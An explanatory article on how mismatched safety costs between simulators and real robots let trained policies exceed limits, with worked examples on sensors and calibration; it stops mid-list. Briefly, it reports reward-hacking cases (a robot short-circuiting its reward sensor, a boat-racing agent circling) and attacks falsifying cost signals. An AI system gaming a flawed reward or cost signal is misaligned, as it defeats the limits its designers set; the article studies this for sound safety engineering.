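# Cost-function mismatch between simulation and reality in safe reinforcement learning

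## What is a cost in safe reinforcement learning, and how can a simulator get it wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. At each time step, the program reads the current state, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward. For a robot, the state is roughly the positions and speeds of its joints and of the things around it, and an action might be a set of motor torques. The rule that turns states into actions is called the policy, and training adjusts it to maximize reward over time. Robots fall over and hit things early in training, so roboticists mostly train the policy in a physics simulator and then copy it onto the real machine. This is called zero-shot transfer if the policy gets no further training on real data.

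Safe reinforcement learning uses a cost alongside the reward to measure harm or the risk of it. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example for robots, in which the reward encourages reaching a goal and the cost represents collisions with obstacles. Keeping the two separate lets the designer set a limit on collisions and leave the algorithm to weigh them against the reward. If the designer instead subtracted a penalty from the reward for each collision, someone would have to decide how many collisions to accept in exchange for reaching the goal sooner.

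### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a distribution over starting states. A transition rule $p(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and two functions, $r(s,a)$ and $c(s,a)$, give the reward and the cost. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks the weight of later steps. The expected cumulative cost of a policy $\pi$ is then

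$$C(\pi; p, c) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

and the expected cumulative reward $J(\pi; p)$ is the same sum with $r$ in place of $c$. The CMDP asks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi; p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi; p, c) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 1 at step 100 counts for about 0.37, and a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100. The limit applies to an average over runs, so a policy that keeps it can still have a bad day. Variants exist: Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give the cost a discount factor of its own, and *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses several costs, each with its own threshold.

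Many algorithms enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which sets the weight on cost. They train the policy to maximise $J(\pi; p) - \lambda\,(C(\pi; p, c) - d)$, raising $\lambda$ while the measured cost exceeds $d$ and lowering it, never below zero, once the cost falls under $d$.

In simulation, the measured cost is whatever the simulator computes. Harm that the simulator misses never raises $\lambda$, so training does not penalize the policy for it.

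### Exact numbers in the simulator, estimates on the robot

In one common benchmark task, a simulated runner earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost of 1 at every step on which its speed exceeds 3.21 metres per second. In another, a simulated robot has to reach a goal on a floor with circular hazard regions, and it incurs a cost of 1 at every step inside one. The robot can roll through these regions because they are not physical obstacles. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) reports tests on navigation with hazards of this sort under a cost limit of 25. If each hazardous step has a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted, that limit allows an average of 25 such steps per episode.

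Both costs are easy to compute in a simulator. It stores the runner's position at every step, so it can calculate speed with a subtraction and a division. For the hazard, it compares the distance between two stored points with a stored radius, and neither calculation needs a sensor. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on grasping with a robot hand, counts this convenience among the gaps between simulation and reality, because simulators often supply perfect values for things like object pose and joint angles.

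A real runner has no such stored speed, so its software has to estimate it from joint encoders and inertial sensors while the feet slip and the inertial readings drift. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that simulators often leave out this drift and model noise as Gaussian with fixed variance, whereas real sensor noise depends on the state and persists from one reading to the next. An estimate that is 0.1 m/s too high at a true speed of 3.15 m/s produces a false violation, and one that is 0.1 m/s too low at 3.25 m/s causes a real violation to be missed. The hazard cost depends on estimates of both the robot's position and the hazard's, each with its own error.

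### One collision, three costs

So the word "cost" covers three different numbers. The simulated cost $c_{\text{sim}}(s,a)$ is the one the simulator assigns during training. The true cost $c_{\text{true}}(s,a)$ is what the same state and action would incur in reality if someone measured it without error. The recorded cost $c_{\text{rec}}$ is what the real robot's sensors and software report. (The true cost still rests on somebody's choice of what to count. If 3.21 m/s is a silly threshold, the true cost is silly too, and a better simulator won't help.)

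Suppose a designer sets a cost of 1 for any contact between a delivery robot and the building, and the robot takes a corner so tightly that its side panel brushes a door handle. In the simulator, the door is a flat box with no handle. Such simplification is ordinary practice. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators replace detailed shapes with bounding volumes, convex pieces or spheres to run in real time, and check for collisions between them only at discrete time steps. The panel clears the box by two centimetres, so the simulated cost is 0. In the real corridor, the panel touches the handle, so the true cost is 1. The robot has no touch-sensitive skin, and its software infers collisions from spikes in motor current. The brush is too light to produce a spike, so the robot's log records the same incorrect cost of 0 as the simulator.

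A simulator can also overestimate cost. If it models a chair as a convex shape, the space between the legs counts as solid, so an arm that reaches safely under the seat incurs a simulated cost of 1 and a true cost of 0. On its own, this error makes the policy overly conservative, which reduces performance but doesn't violate the cost limit.

### Cost, dynamics and observation

Cost mismatch means that $c_{\text{sim}}(s,a)$ and $c_{\text{true}}(s,a)$ differ at the same state and action. For example, a hospital robot might follow its simulated path to the millimetre, but the keep-out zone taped on the floor extends ten centimetres beyond the zone in the simulator's map. The simulator then gives the wrong cost for positions in that ten-centimetre strip, even though it predicts the robot's motion correctly.

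Under dynamics mismatch, the same state and action lead to a different next state in reality than in simulation. For example, the hospital robot brakes on a freshly waxed floor and slides past the point where it stopped in simulation.

Observation mismatch affects the policy's input. For example, low sun on a depth camera can make a glass door disappear from the image. The robot then drives on, although the same policy would have stopped if it had received the true state.

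Write $p_{\text{sim}}$ and $p_{\text{real}}$ for the simulated and real transition rules. The difference between the cost that matters and the cost that training controls then splits in two:

$$C(\pi; p_{\text{real}}, c_{\text{true}}) - C(\pi; p_{\text{sim}}, c_{\text{sim}}) = \underbrace{C(\pi; p_{\text{real}}, c_{\text{true}}) - C(\pi; p_{\text{sim}}, c_{\text{true}})}_{\text{dynamics mismatch}} + \underbrace{C(\pi; p_{\text{sim}}, c_{\text{true}}) - C(\pi; p_{\text{sim}}, c_{\text{sim}})}_{\text{cost mismatch}}$$

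This is a derivation, not a published theorem, and it only adds and subtracts the middle term. A perfect physics engine would make the dynamics part zero but could leave the cost part unchanged. The size of the cost part depends on how often the policy visits states where the two costs differ. Observation mismatch has no separate part because the formula assumes the policy sees the true state. On a robot, observation errors change which action the policy picks in a given state, so they effectively change $\pi$.

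A fourth error, underestimating the simulated cost, comes from the learning algorithm rather than the simulator. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* compares "estimated and true cost values" in a simulated benchmark, where "true" can only mean correct under the simulator's rules. This underestimation is a statistical problem that would remain even if the simulated cost matched reality exactly.

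### Where cost mismatch comes from

The main sources are sensor noise, calibration error and contact physics, and they enter by different routes.

Sensor noise is error that varies from reading to reading. It corrupts the recorded cost directly, and it affects the simulated cost when engineers fit that cost to logged readings or compute it from a simulated sensor whose noise distribution has the wrong shape.

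Calibration error is a persistent offset or a wrong scale, such as a force sensor that reads two newtons low or a map shifted ten centimetres relative to the building. Averaging more readings does not reduce it. If engineers copy the shifted map into the simulator, every simulated hazard is in the wrong place.

When real objects touch, their materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. Aljalbout and colleagues write that simulators simplify this to stay fast, using point contacts, linearised friction or spring-and-damper models. A cost on contact force is computed directly from the simulator's contact model. That model also determines how the robot moves after contact, so a bad one will often produce both cost mismatch and dynamics mismatch.

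### What domain randomisation varies

The most popular defence against an inaccurate simulator is domain randomisation, which means training over many simulators whose parameters the engineer draws at random, so that the policy does not depend on one setting. The parameters can include textures and lighting, sensor and action noise, masses, inertias and delays. As and colleagues write the constrained version as follows, with $\xi$ for the parameters and $\mu$ for the distribution that they come from:

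$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\, J(\pi; p_\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\, C(\pi; p_\xi, c) \le d.$$

In randomised training, the limit applies to the average cost over simulators. If a policy has a cost of 10 in one simulator and 40 in another, and the two are equally likely, the average is 25 and the policy meets a limit of 25. A real robot that behaves like the second simulator would still exceed that limit. This averaging is one reason, according to As and colleagues, why randomised training can underestimate the real cost.

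The formula also has $\xi$ on the transition rule but not on the cost, because the problem is set up so that the real environment has the same reward and cost functions as every simulated one, and only the dynamics differ. Tangri and Calliess likewise define the simulation as "differing only in state-transition dynamics and initial-state distribution". Under either definition the simulated cost equals the true cost, so the cost part of the split above is zero by assumption. (Whether guarantees proved this way still help when the cost is wrong is a separate question.) The assumption is reasonable when the cost is a simple formula applied to a state that the robot knows exactly, which is not the case in the door handle example.

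### How surveys divide the gap

Surveys of sim-to-real transfer recognize that the reward can be wrong. In *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025) use the elements of a Markov decision process to divide the problem into observation, action, transition and reward gaps. The action gap arises because simulated actions are often coarse and take effect at once, while real motors lag. The reward gap arises because researchers design rewards around the simulator they have and leave real situations uncovered, and because delayed or coarse actions change the outcomes on which the reward depends. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the same four gaps to AI agents that call software tools. Their paper explicitly builds on the earlier survey and shares an author with it, so the two are better read as one classification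 than as independent support for a reward gap.

Aljalbout and colleagues define the reality gap more narrowly, as "mainly" a dynamics gap and a perception gap. The dynamics gap is

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D\big(p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,p_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big],$$

where $D$ is some measure of dissimilarity and the average runs over states and actions from the real system. The perception gap does the same for the sensor models. Neither expression contains a reward or a cost. It follows that two worlds with identical physics and identical sensors have a gap of zero on both measures, even if one of them charges for a collision that the other ignores.

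Their list of causes goes beyond the definition. Under system design, they note that simulated rewards may rely on privileged data, such as exact collisions, that a real robot cannot access, so rewards in simulation and reality differ. This is the closest any of the surveys here comes to describing cost mismatch. They see the harm mainly in controllers that need the reward signal during operation. With a safety limit, the problem starts earlier, because training limits a quantity that nobody can check on the robot.

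*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into observation mismatch and interaction mismatch, with no category for reward. It includes calibration and simplified contact, but as reasons why simulated motion differs from real motion.

None of these classifications treats safety costs separately. Da and colleagues discuss safety as a priority in robotics and an open challenge, and they recommend building safety constraints into training. But their measure of the gap assumes that the evaluation metric applies in the same way in the simulator and on the robot, which is not true of a mismatched cost. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* discusses safety mechanisms in the form of virtual walls that exist on the real robot but not in the simulation, because they change how the robot behaves. In the paper by Liu and colleagues, "cost" means latency and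 usage fees.

Safety costs do not fit well under the reward gap, even though a cost, like a reward, is a function of state and action. A reward only has to rank policies correctly, while a cost has to have the right magnitude. In the CMDP above, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but adding it to every cost can push a safe policy over the limit. Potential-based shaping, one of the remedies that Da and colleagues list for the reward gap, adds intermediate rewards without changing the best policy. It does not ensure that a cost of 24 in the simulator stays below 25 on the robot.

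## How far can a wrong cost function push real costs over the limit?

If a simulator fails to register a collision in a corridor that the robot never enters, the error does no harm. Training can greatly change how often the policy reaches states with such errors, even though it doesn't change the errors themselves.

### The cost term and the dynamics term

The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times it visits each pair of state and action. In the simulator, this is

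$$\rho_{\text{sim}}^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi, p_{\text{sim}}).$$

The entries of the occupancy measure add up to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The expected cumulative cost is the sum of each entry times the cost at that state and action. Changing the cost function doesn't change the entries for the same policy in the simulator, so the cost part of the gap is the sum of each entry times $c_{\text{true}} - c_{\text{sim}}$. Dividing the occupancy measure by its total gives a probability distribution, $\bar\rho_{\text{sim}}^{\pi}$, and turns that sum into an average.

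The dynamics part takes one more step. Let $V(s)$ be the expected cumulative true cost from state $s$ onwards on the real robot. Run the policy in the simulator and, at every step, take the average $V$ of the next state under the real transition rule and subtract the average under the simulated rule. When these differences are discounted and added up, the intermediate terms cancel and leave exactly the dynamics part. As and colleagues use this identity, a standard one known as the telescoping lemma, and bound the result by how far apart the simulated and real next states are. Together, the two parts give

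$$C(\pi; p_{\text{real}}, c_{\text{true}}) - C(\pi; p_{\text{sim}}, c_{\text{sim}}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{\bar\rho_{\text{sim}}^{\pi}}\big[c_{\text{true}}(s,a) - c_{\text{sim}}(s,a)\big]}_{\text{cost term}} + \underbrace{\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{\bar\rho_{\text{sim}}^{\pi}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p_{\text{real}}} V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p_{\text{sim}}} V(s')\Big]}_{\text{dynamics term}}$$

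The combined formula is a derivation, not a published theorem. Both averages run over states that the policy visits in simulation, so an engineer can sample those states before deployment, but determining the true cost in them is hard.

The true cost also appears in the dynamics term, through $V$. If the real robot skids into a door handle and the simulated robot does not, that counts as a dynamics error. But an engineer who estimates this error with the simulator's cost function, which assigns no cost to hitting handles, will get zero.

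### The worst case

Suppose the simulated cost is never off by more than $e$ at any state and action. The average error is then at most $e$ too, so the cost term is at most

$$\frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

No smaller bound holds in general, because a simulator that underestimates the cost by $e$ at every step reaches it exactly. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost limit of 5, underestimating by 0.05 per step is enough to double the real cost, from 5 to 10. Small errors matter just as much without discounting. The benchmark runs in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* last up to 1,000 steps and have a cost limit of 25. If every step counts equally, a full-length run reaches that limit at an average cost of 0.025 per step, and underestimating by the same amount would double the real cost.

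This bound is useless for a yes-or-no cost, because one missed collision makes $e$ equal to 1 and the bound equal to 100, which is already the most any policy can cost. Counting the simulator's errors is more informative. The cost term is 100 times the difference between the share of discounted time in which the simulator misses a real event and the share in which it reports a false one. Each percentage point of discounted time with missed events adds 1 to the real cost.

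### Errors spread evenly

The mildest case is when the simulator undercounts costs at a rate that doesn't depend on where the robot is or what it does. For example, if the simulator registers a random 80% of real cost events, every policy's simulated cost is 80% of its real cost. A policy exactly at the limit of 5 in simulation then has a real cost of $5 / 0.8 = 6.25$.

That 25% overshoot may or may not matter, but it is predictable. The simulator still ranks all policies correctly by cost, and training returns the policy that would have been best under a real limit of 6.25. An engineer who knew the 80% figure could train to a simulated limit of 4, and Tangri and Calliess allow for this by giving the simulator its own cost limit.

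### Errors on the route that pays

In this example, the error depends on the route. A delivery robot can take a slow corridor or a fast one, and the fast one earns more reward. The simulator records cost events correctly in the slow corridor but registers only a tenth of them in the fast one. The robot moves exactly as simulated. The numbers are invented, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a limit of 5 as before.

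| Route | True cost per step | Simulated cost per step | True cumulative cost | Simulated cumulative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.04 | 0.04 | 4 | 4 |
| Fast | 0.20 | 0.02 | 20 | 2 |

With correct costs, the trained policy would take the slow route in almost every run. The limit applies to the average cost, so the best policy would take the fast route in one run out of sixteen, which brings the average to exactly 5. With the simulated costs, the fast route has a higher reward and a lower cost, so the trained policy takes it every time. Its simulated cost is 2, but its real cost is 20, four times the limit.

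The Lagrange multiplier doesn't help, because the measured cost of 2 is below the limit and the multiplier falls to zero. If the robot can go even faster, and the simulation still detects one in ten violations, the true cost could rise to 50 before the measured cost exceeds the limit. Tightening the limit doesn't help either, because any limit low enough to exclude the fast route, with its measured cost of 2, also excludes the slow route, with its measured cost of 4.

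Suppose an engineer had checked the simulator before training, using an older policy that strays into the fast corridor in one run out of a hundred. That policy's true cost averages 4.16 and its simulated cost averages 3.98, so the simulator records about 96% of the true cost, which most people would accept. After training, the same simulator records only 10%. The cost function is the same, but the policy now spends all its time where the function is wrong, so the gap between true and simulated cost has grown from 0.18 to 18.

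### Why training finds the errors

Training looks for the highest-reward policy that appears to stay within the cost limit. The limit only matters if it rules out some rewarding behaviour, so there are usually policies that would earn more reward but exceed it. If the simulator overestimates the cost of one of these policies, the policy stays excluded. If the simulator underestimates the cost enough, the policy appears to meet the limit, and it earns more reward than the safe ones. So even if a simulator's errors are as often too high as too low, it will tend to underestimate the cost of the trained policy.

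The risk also grows with the number of alternatives. Suppose a building has 200 shortcuts, each with a true cost of 20 and an independent 1% chance that the simulator underestimates its cost enough to bring it under the limit. A robot that picks a shortcut at random will pick an underestimated one 1% of the time. But training compares all 200, and the chance that at least one is underestimated is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. Spot checks at random states are therefore weak evidence about the final policy.

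As and colleagues show the same pull in a small example where the dynamics are wrong. A robot chooses between two actions, and either one may lead to a state that yields a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step from then on. The action that leads there more often earns more reward, and in simulation its cost is exactly at the limit. In reality, both actions lead there slightly more often than the simulator predicts, so the trained policy exceeds the limit, although the other action would have been safe. This happens for any mismatch above zero, but the excess shrinks with the mismatch. In the corridor example, by contrast, a fault that barely showed in the pre-training check produced a cost of four times the limit.

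*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) describes a more recent example, in which a simulation-trained policy found a quick way to the goal in the simulator but got stuck when it tried it in the real world. The fault was again in the dynamics. The paper proposes keeping the new policy close to one that learned from real interaction, which limits how far training can exploit simulator errors. Its theory also assumes that the simulator correctly ranks the policies that are possible in the real world. A correct ranking is not enough to keep real costs under a limit, as the example of the simulator that registers 80% of events showed.

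A state whose simulated cost is too low is harmless if the policy gains no reward by going through it, or if training never explores far enough to find it. But algorithms that explore better find more of these states, so the risk tends to grow as training improves.

### The earlier theory of corrupted rewards

Mathematical work on learning from a wrong signal predates the work on safe transfer, and most of it deals with rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) adds a corruption function to the ordinary decision process. At each state, this function turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes, which may be higher or lower. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In another, an agent trained on a boat-racing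 game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and losing every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so a modest error in the score was enough to make the agent circle instead of race.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" considers but rejects the assumption that the observed reward is never off by more than a small amount, which is the same kind of assumption as the $e$ in the bound above. All of the paper's examples violate it, because a corrupt state can show a high reward when the true reward is zero. The paper instead limits the number of corrupt states and allows an error of any size in each. This fits yes-or-no costs much better, because a missed collision is never a small error.

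Their results under that assumption are mostly discouraging. If the corruption is unrestricted, each possible world has a counterpart in which high true rewards are low and low ones are high, yet the agent observes the same rewards in both. It must therefore behave the same way in both, and it does badly in at least one. Everitt and colleagues then allowed only a few corrupt states, made rewarding states plentiful, and let the agent go anywhere and stay there. Even under these easier conditions, they could still construct environments with $n$ suspect states in which the agent loses $1 - 1/n$ of reward per step in the long run, or 0.99 with a hundred such states. An agent that knew the rewards might be corrupt, and treated them only as evidence of the true ones, did no better.

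The same argument applies to simulated costs, though the paper does not extend it to them. Two real buildings can have door handles in different places and still correspond to the same simulator. Training then returns the same policy for both, and more simulation cannot reveal which building the robot will work in.

The paper also reports a small experiment on a grid. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one to four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. With one goal tile, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, ended up with an average observed reward of 0.923 and an average true reward of 0.0085. With four goal tiles, the average true reward was practically the same, at 0.0092, because the corrupt tile still showed a slightly higher reward than any goal tile. Everitt and colleagues point out that the corrupt states in their examples are exactly the ones the agent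 prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption were random. They connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that most measures of success stop being good measures once people use them as targets.

Their partial remedy was an agent that picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above some threshold. On the grid with four goal tiles, this raised the average true reward to between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, with large variation between runs. The remedy would help less with a cost limit. A robot that chooses evenly between the fast and slow corridors has an average real cost of 12. To bring that average down to 5, it would need sixteen equally likely routes, fifteen with a cost of 4 and one with a cost of 20.

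In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, Huang and Zhu (2019) studied what an attacker could achieve by falsifying the costs a Q-learning agent receives. Their main case is an attacker who always gives the same false cost for the same state and action, as an ordinary simulator error does. They proved that learning still converges as long as the false costs are bounded, so a smooth training curve is no evidence that the costs are right.

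The paper also shows that the learned values change at a limited rate as the costs change, and that there is a region of false costs within which the attacker can never bring about the policy they want. Small errors can therefore be harmless. But under certain conditions, the attacker can bring about any policy while falsifying costs in only some of the states. The paper's agent minimises cost and has no limit to keep. With a limit, an error can do damage even when the policy stays the same, because the real cost of that policy may already be too high.

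### When the simulator overcharges

If the simulated cost is at least as high as the true cost at every state and action, the cost term is zero or negative, so the mismatch reduces reward but not safety. A simulator that overestimates the cost by a quarter everywhere turns a limit of 5 into a real limit of 4, and the robot drives more slowly or takes longer detours than it needs to. The method of As and colleagues deliberately adds a penalty to the cost, and they acknowledge that it has this drawback. Any such penalty leaves fewer policies to choose from, and the robot may avoid high-reward regions that are safe in reality but uncertain in the simulator.

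If the simulator overstates costs enough, no policy can meet the limit in simulation. Suppose a simulated robot stands slightly inside the floor, and the simulator reports a false contact on 6% of steps whatever the robot does. Every policy then has a simulated cost of at least 6, which is above the limit of 5. A Lagrange multiplier will keep rising without bound, and the policy will end up minimising cost and practically ignoring reward. The robot might not move at all. This is annoying, but the engineer notices it before deployment, whereas they don't notice when the simulator understates costs.

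Overestimating costs is safe only if the simulator does it everywhere. Suppose a good route has a real cost of 4 but a simulated cost of 6, and a worse route has a real cost of 20 but a simulated cost of 2. The policy would have taken the good route if its cost had been simulated correctly. Instead, the overestimate puts that route over the limit, and the robot takes the dangerous one. Averaging errors over the whole map would miss this problem because overestimates would cancel underestimates.

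### Why thresholds make it worse

The simulated runner from the previous section incurs a cost of 1 on every step above 3.21 metres per second. Suppose someone sets the simulator's threshold 0.02 m/s too high, at 3.23. The runner earns reward for speed, so training pushes it up to the threshold, and it might settle at 3.22. At that speed its simulated cost is 0, but its true cost is 1 at every step, or 100 in total, the highest possible.

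With a graded cost equal to the amount by which the runner exceeds the threshold, the true cost at 3.22 m/s is 0.01 per step, or 1 in total. If a graded cost changes by at most $L$ for each unit of the measured quantity, an error of $\delta$ in that quantity changes the cumulative cost by at most $L\delta/(1-\gamma)$. A yes-or-no cost has no such $L$ because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. The true and simulated costs differ by 1 whenever the quantity lies in the narrow band between their thresholds, so the difference in cumulative cost depends on how much time the policy spends there.

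If the runner's speed were spread evenly between 0 and 4 m/s, it would be in that band 0.5% of the time, and the excess would be 0.5. Training keeps it there all the time. Reward usually increases in the direction the threshold blocks, so a good policy will stay right next to the threshold, just as a robot taking the shortest path will follow the edge of a keep-out zone.

Graded costs have drawbacks. Their units differ from those of a threshold cost, so someone has to choose a new limit, and a graded cost with a very steep slope behaves much like a threshold. They may also measure the wrong thing. If any contact with a patient is unacceptable but a light contact adds almost nothing to the cost, a policy can make many light contacts and stay within the limit.

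### Errors in the learned cost estimate

The learning algorithm can also underestimate costs, separately from any error in the simulator. Many algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to predict the long-run cost of an action, and this prediction can be too low. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* traces the error to how the critic is updated. When the policy is over the limit, the update adds the current cost to the discounted estimate for the next action with the lowest estimated cost. Noise makes some estimates too low, and choosing the lowest estimate favours those.

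For instance, suppose two actions both have a true long-run cost of 10, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The lower estimate is 9 in three cases out of four and 11 in the fourth, so it averages 9.5, which is too low even though each estimate's error averages zero. This is the selection effect again, here caused by noise in the learner's own estimates. Each update then passes the bias on to the estimates for earlier states.

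For two established algorithms, critics' cost estimates were consistently lower than the average cost over 1,000 simulated episodes. This bias can compound with cost mismatch. If a critic estimates a cost of 5 when the simulated cost is 6.25, and the simulator registers 80% of real events, the real cost is about 7.8.

The paper's remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states in memory and adds an extra cost near them, with a correction that pulls the estimate back towards the cost observed in episodes. In tests, this brought the critic's bias close to zero. The researchers note that their benchmark supplies costs without noise, whereas real costs may be noisy and may not match the true cost of a state. They suggest using expected cumulative cost to decide which states to store, so that single outliers matter less. That may help with random noise, but not with events to which the simulator assigns no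 cost, because the memory stores only states that the simulator has marked as costly. For example, if a robot brushes a door handle and the simulated cost is 0, that state is not stored.

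## What do sensor noise and calibration error do to a safety limit?

In simulation, the policy can receive the exact state, and the training algorithm can receive the exact simulated cost. On the robot, both have to come from sensors, and sensor errors do different kinds of harm depending on whether they affect the state or the cost.

### Wrong observations and wrong cost readings

Suppose a robot arm wipes a table and must not press harder than 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. The policy adjusts the arm's push using a force sensor in the wrist. If the sensor reads low, the arm presses harder. This is observation mismatch, and it raises the true cost by changing the policy's actions.

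The robot's software also uses force readings to compute the recorded cost, which is 1 for each step above 50 N. A monitor may use this cost to stop the arm, engineers to judge whether the policy is safe, and a learning algorithm to train the policy further. An error in the recorded cost changes what they do next without directly changing how hard the arm presses.

In zero-shot transfer, the policy no longer learns, so errors in the measured cost don't change its actions. Sensor noise and calibration error can make the policy act less safely only by corrupting its observations. Wrong cost readings can still affect whether a monitor intervenes and whether anyone notices a problem. They affect the policy itself if training continues on the robot or if engineers use the logs to refit the simulated cost for further training.

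The same sensor often supplies both the policy's input and the cost measurement. Suppose the policy learned in simulation to hold 47 N, and the real sensor reads 5 N low. The policy pushes until the sensor reads 47 N, when the true force is 52 N and over the limit. The log also contains 47 N, so the recorded cost is 0 at exactly the steps where the true cost is 1.

### A 50-newton limit and a noisy sensor

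Suppose the sensor's noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 N, and its calibration offset is $b$. At a true force of $f$, the probability that one reading exceeds the limit is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{f + b - 50}{5}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The sensor is invented, and the figures below are derivations from this formula.

| True force | Chance of a reading above 50 N, no offset | Same, with an offset of −5 N |
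|---|---|---|
| 40 N (safe) | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 49 N (safe) | 42% | 12% |
| 52 N (unsafe) | 66% | 27% |
| 60 N (unsafe) | 98% | 84% |

A true force of 52 N passes as safe about 34.5% of the time with noise alone, and 73% of the time if the sensor also reads 5 N low.

Noise also causes false alarms. At a steady, safe 40 N, a single reading rarely exceeds the limit, but over 100 independent readings the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.977^{100}$, or about 90%. If the sensor takes 100 readings a second and the monitor stops the arm at the first reading above the limit, the arm will rarely work for more than a second or two. With the −5 N offset, that chance falls to 13%, so an engineer who compared sensors by their false alarms would prefer the one that reads low.

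The effect on cumulative cost depends on the forces the policy applies. In a run of 1,000 steps with a cost limit of 25 and no discounting, a policy that holds 40 N throughout has a true cost of 0 but an average recorded cost of 23, close to the limit. A second policy barely touches the table except for brief pushes of 52 N. If it makes 38 pushes, its true cost is 38 but its recorded cost averages 25. With the −5 N offset, it can make 91 pushes before its average recorded cost reaches 25. An algorithm that learns on the robot will therefore penalize the safe policy and accept one whose true cost exceeds the limit.

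### Why averaging removes noise but not an offset

If the errors are independent, averaging $n$ readings divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so 25 readings reduce it from 5 N to 1 N. If the sensor has no offset, a true force of 52 N then passes as safe only 2.3% of the time. With an offset of −5 N, the average is centered on 47 N, and averaging raises the chance that the force passes as safe from 73% to 99.9%.

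So averaging can make things worse. Suppose the arm earns more reward for pressing harder and learns on the robot, again with a recorded cost of at most 25 in 1,000 steps. The highest steady force that stays within this limit is as follows.

| Cost computed from | No offset | Offset of −5 N |
|---|---|---|
| Single readings | 40.2 N | 45.2 N |
| Averages of 25 readings | 48.0 N | 53.0 N |

With single readings, the noise acts as an unintended safety margin because it causes so many false alarms that the arm stays below 50 N despite the offset. Averaging the readings removes the false alarms, and the arm then exceeds the true limit at every step.

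Averaging reduces noise less on real sensors than the formula predicts, because real noise persists from one reading to the next, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one, averaging 25 readings only reduces the standard deviation to 3.5 N. Averaging can also flatten a short contact spike until it disappears.

A routine tool change can introduce an offset in a force sensor. Suppose a technician zeroes the wrist sensor and then fits a gripper that is half a kilogram heavier. When the arm presses down on a table, the table pushes the gripper up while the extra weight pulls it down, so the sensor underestimates the contact force by 4.9 N. When the arm presses sideways against a wall, the extra weight no longer acts along the direction of pressing, so the error in that direction disappears. When the arm presses up against a ceiling, the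 sensor overestimates the force by 4.9 N. A calibration error is therefore repeatable, but it can vary with the direction of contact.

The same goes for a camera's pose (its position and angle). If the software has the angle wrong by one degree, an object two metres away appears about 3.5 cm to the side of its true position, and one four metres away appears about 7 cm off. Averaging a thousand frames reduces the noise but doesn't remove this offset. Hazards on one side of the robot's path seem further away than they are, and hazards on the other side seem closer. These errors may average out to zero across the whole room, but the robot still passes too close to the hazards that seem further away.

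More data from the same sensor can't reveal such an offset, because a true force of 52 N read 5 N low gives the same reading as a true 47 N read correctly. The engineer needs an independent reference, such as a known weight hung from the wrist or a surveyed point in the camera's view.

### The worst observation errors within a range

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, studied how much damage small observation errors can do to a policy that was safe without them. They trained policies in simulation and then let an attacker change each number in the observation by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker alters only the policy's input, not the true state or the cost function. The researchers also had ordinary sensor and perception errors in mind, and used the attack to search for the worst one. The search includes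 constant calibration offsets smaller than $\epsilon$.

"On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations" calls a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy within the cost limit. Every tempting policy must exceed the limit, because no policy within the limit can earn more than the best one. The paper also proves, for a slightly enlarged class of policies, that when tempting policies exist, the best safe policy has an expected cost exactly at the limit. Any observation error that raises this cost therefore breaks the limit.

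The study compares five attacks:

- The random attack picks any observation within the range.
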